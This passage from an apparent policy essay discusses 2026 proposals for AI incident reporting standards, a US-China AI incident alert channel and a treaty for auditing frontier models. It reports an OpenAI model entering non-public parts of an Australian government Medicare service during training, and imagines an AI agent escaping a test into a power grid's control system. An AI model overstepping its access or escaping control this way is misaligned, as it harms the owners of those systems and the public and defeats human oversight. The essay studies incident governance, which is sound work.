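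The September version, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, emphasized American leadership more. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the US government to work through CAISI and with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI. These would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

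Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI also recommended shared measures for classifying alignment incidents and common ways to track, report and respond to them. An alignment incident is a case in which a model does something its developer did not intend, such as getting round a restriction. Both would apply to incidents during testing as well as after release.

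An incident at OpenAI illustrates the need for a common scale for classifying AI incidents. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. One company might class this as serious because a model broke into a government system, and another as minor because there was no evidence that personal data leaked. It is also hard to say whether the incident happened in testing or in the real world, since the model was in training but the Australian system was real. With a common scale, a regulator could at least compare OpenAI's incidents with another developer's.

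The company has an interest in how such a scale turns out, because a high threshold for "serious" would spare it a lot of reporting. Curi expected industry recommendations to strongly influence American policy. But developers know the most about these incidents, and OpenAI had disclosed six of them five days earlier (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It would probably be sensible to use what the companies know and let someone else set the threshold.

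CAISI is a slightly awkward choice of leader. It hosted the San Diego meeting and has plenty of expertise, but the reports on the second and third joint exercises do not list the United States as a participant. Singapore and Britain have done more in practice to get institutes to test together.

### The American and Chinese alert channel

The day before OpenAI published its proposal, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents that threatened national security. The two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

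It accepted within a week. After President Xi's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

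This is close to what Fort thought the two countries could manage. She had named incident response as the best subject for them because it builds trust without requiring shared values. But she expected the American institute and a Chinese counterpart to negotiate, and finance officials did so instead. The officials may have been quicker than the institutes would have been, but they are less able to say what kind of model behaviour should trigger a warning.

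EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement from either government on what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what each side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

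If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and got into the control system of an American power grid, a prompt warning from Beijing could persuade Washington that this was an accident. But the official who sent it would have to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of a model, reveal something about what the model can do, and trust the Americans to believe the explanation. A fixed threshold for sending warnings would make this easier, because a warning would then be routine rather than a confession. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust.

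In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the alert channel is working yet.

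### Who would be left out

The channel would be poorly suited to the Australian incident. If American officials judged it serious enough, they would warn China, even though the model had not touched Chinese systems. The published terms would not require them to warn Australia. Australia could at least raise the matter in the network, but Brazil and Indonesia could use neither forum, even though an escaped model could also reach their hospitals and power stations.

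OpenAI's plan would include more countries, but those outside the network would join late or not at all, and China might refuse to follow standards written under American leadership. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes its ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Two sets of testing standards would be worse than one, but if both camps published their methods, each could repeat the other's tests. The experts in that discussion also wanted independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, which would help countries that cannot afford an institute of their own.

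None of these arrangements would stop a developer from releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the developer gave an institute access, the institute might discover the danger and could then warn its own government. In most member countries the institute could not demand access or delay the release, although the EU's AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models. The alert channel might carry news of an attack afterwards. OpenAI's incident rules would cover testing, but a high score on a biological test is not obviously an "incident" if the model did what the testers asked.

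Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would change this. Developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training computation would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management, and a network of institutes could order them to pause if the risk was unacceptable. The institutes would need to agree on a test for risk and a limit, and governments would have to be willing to let foreign officials halt a domestic company's work. The present network has made some progress towards an agreed test.
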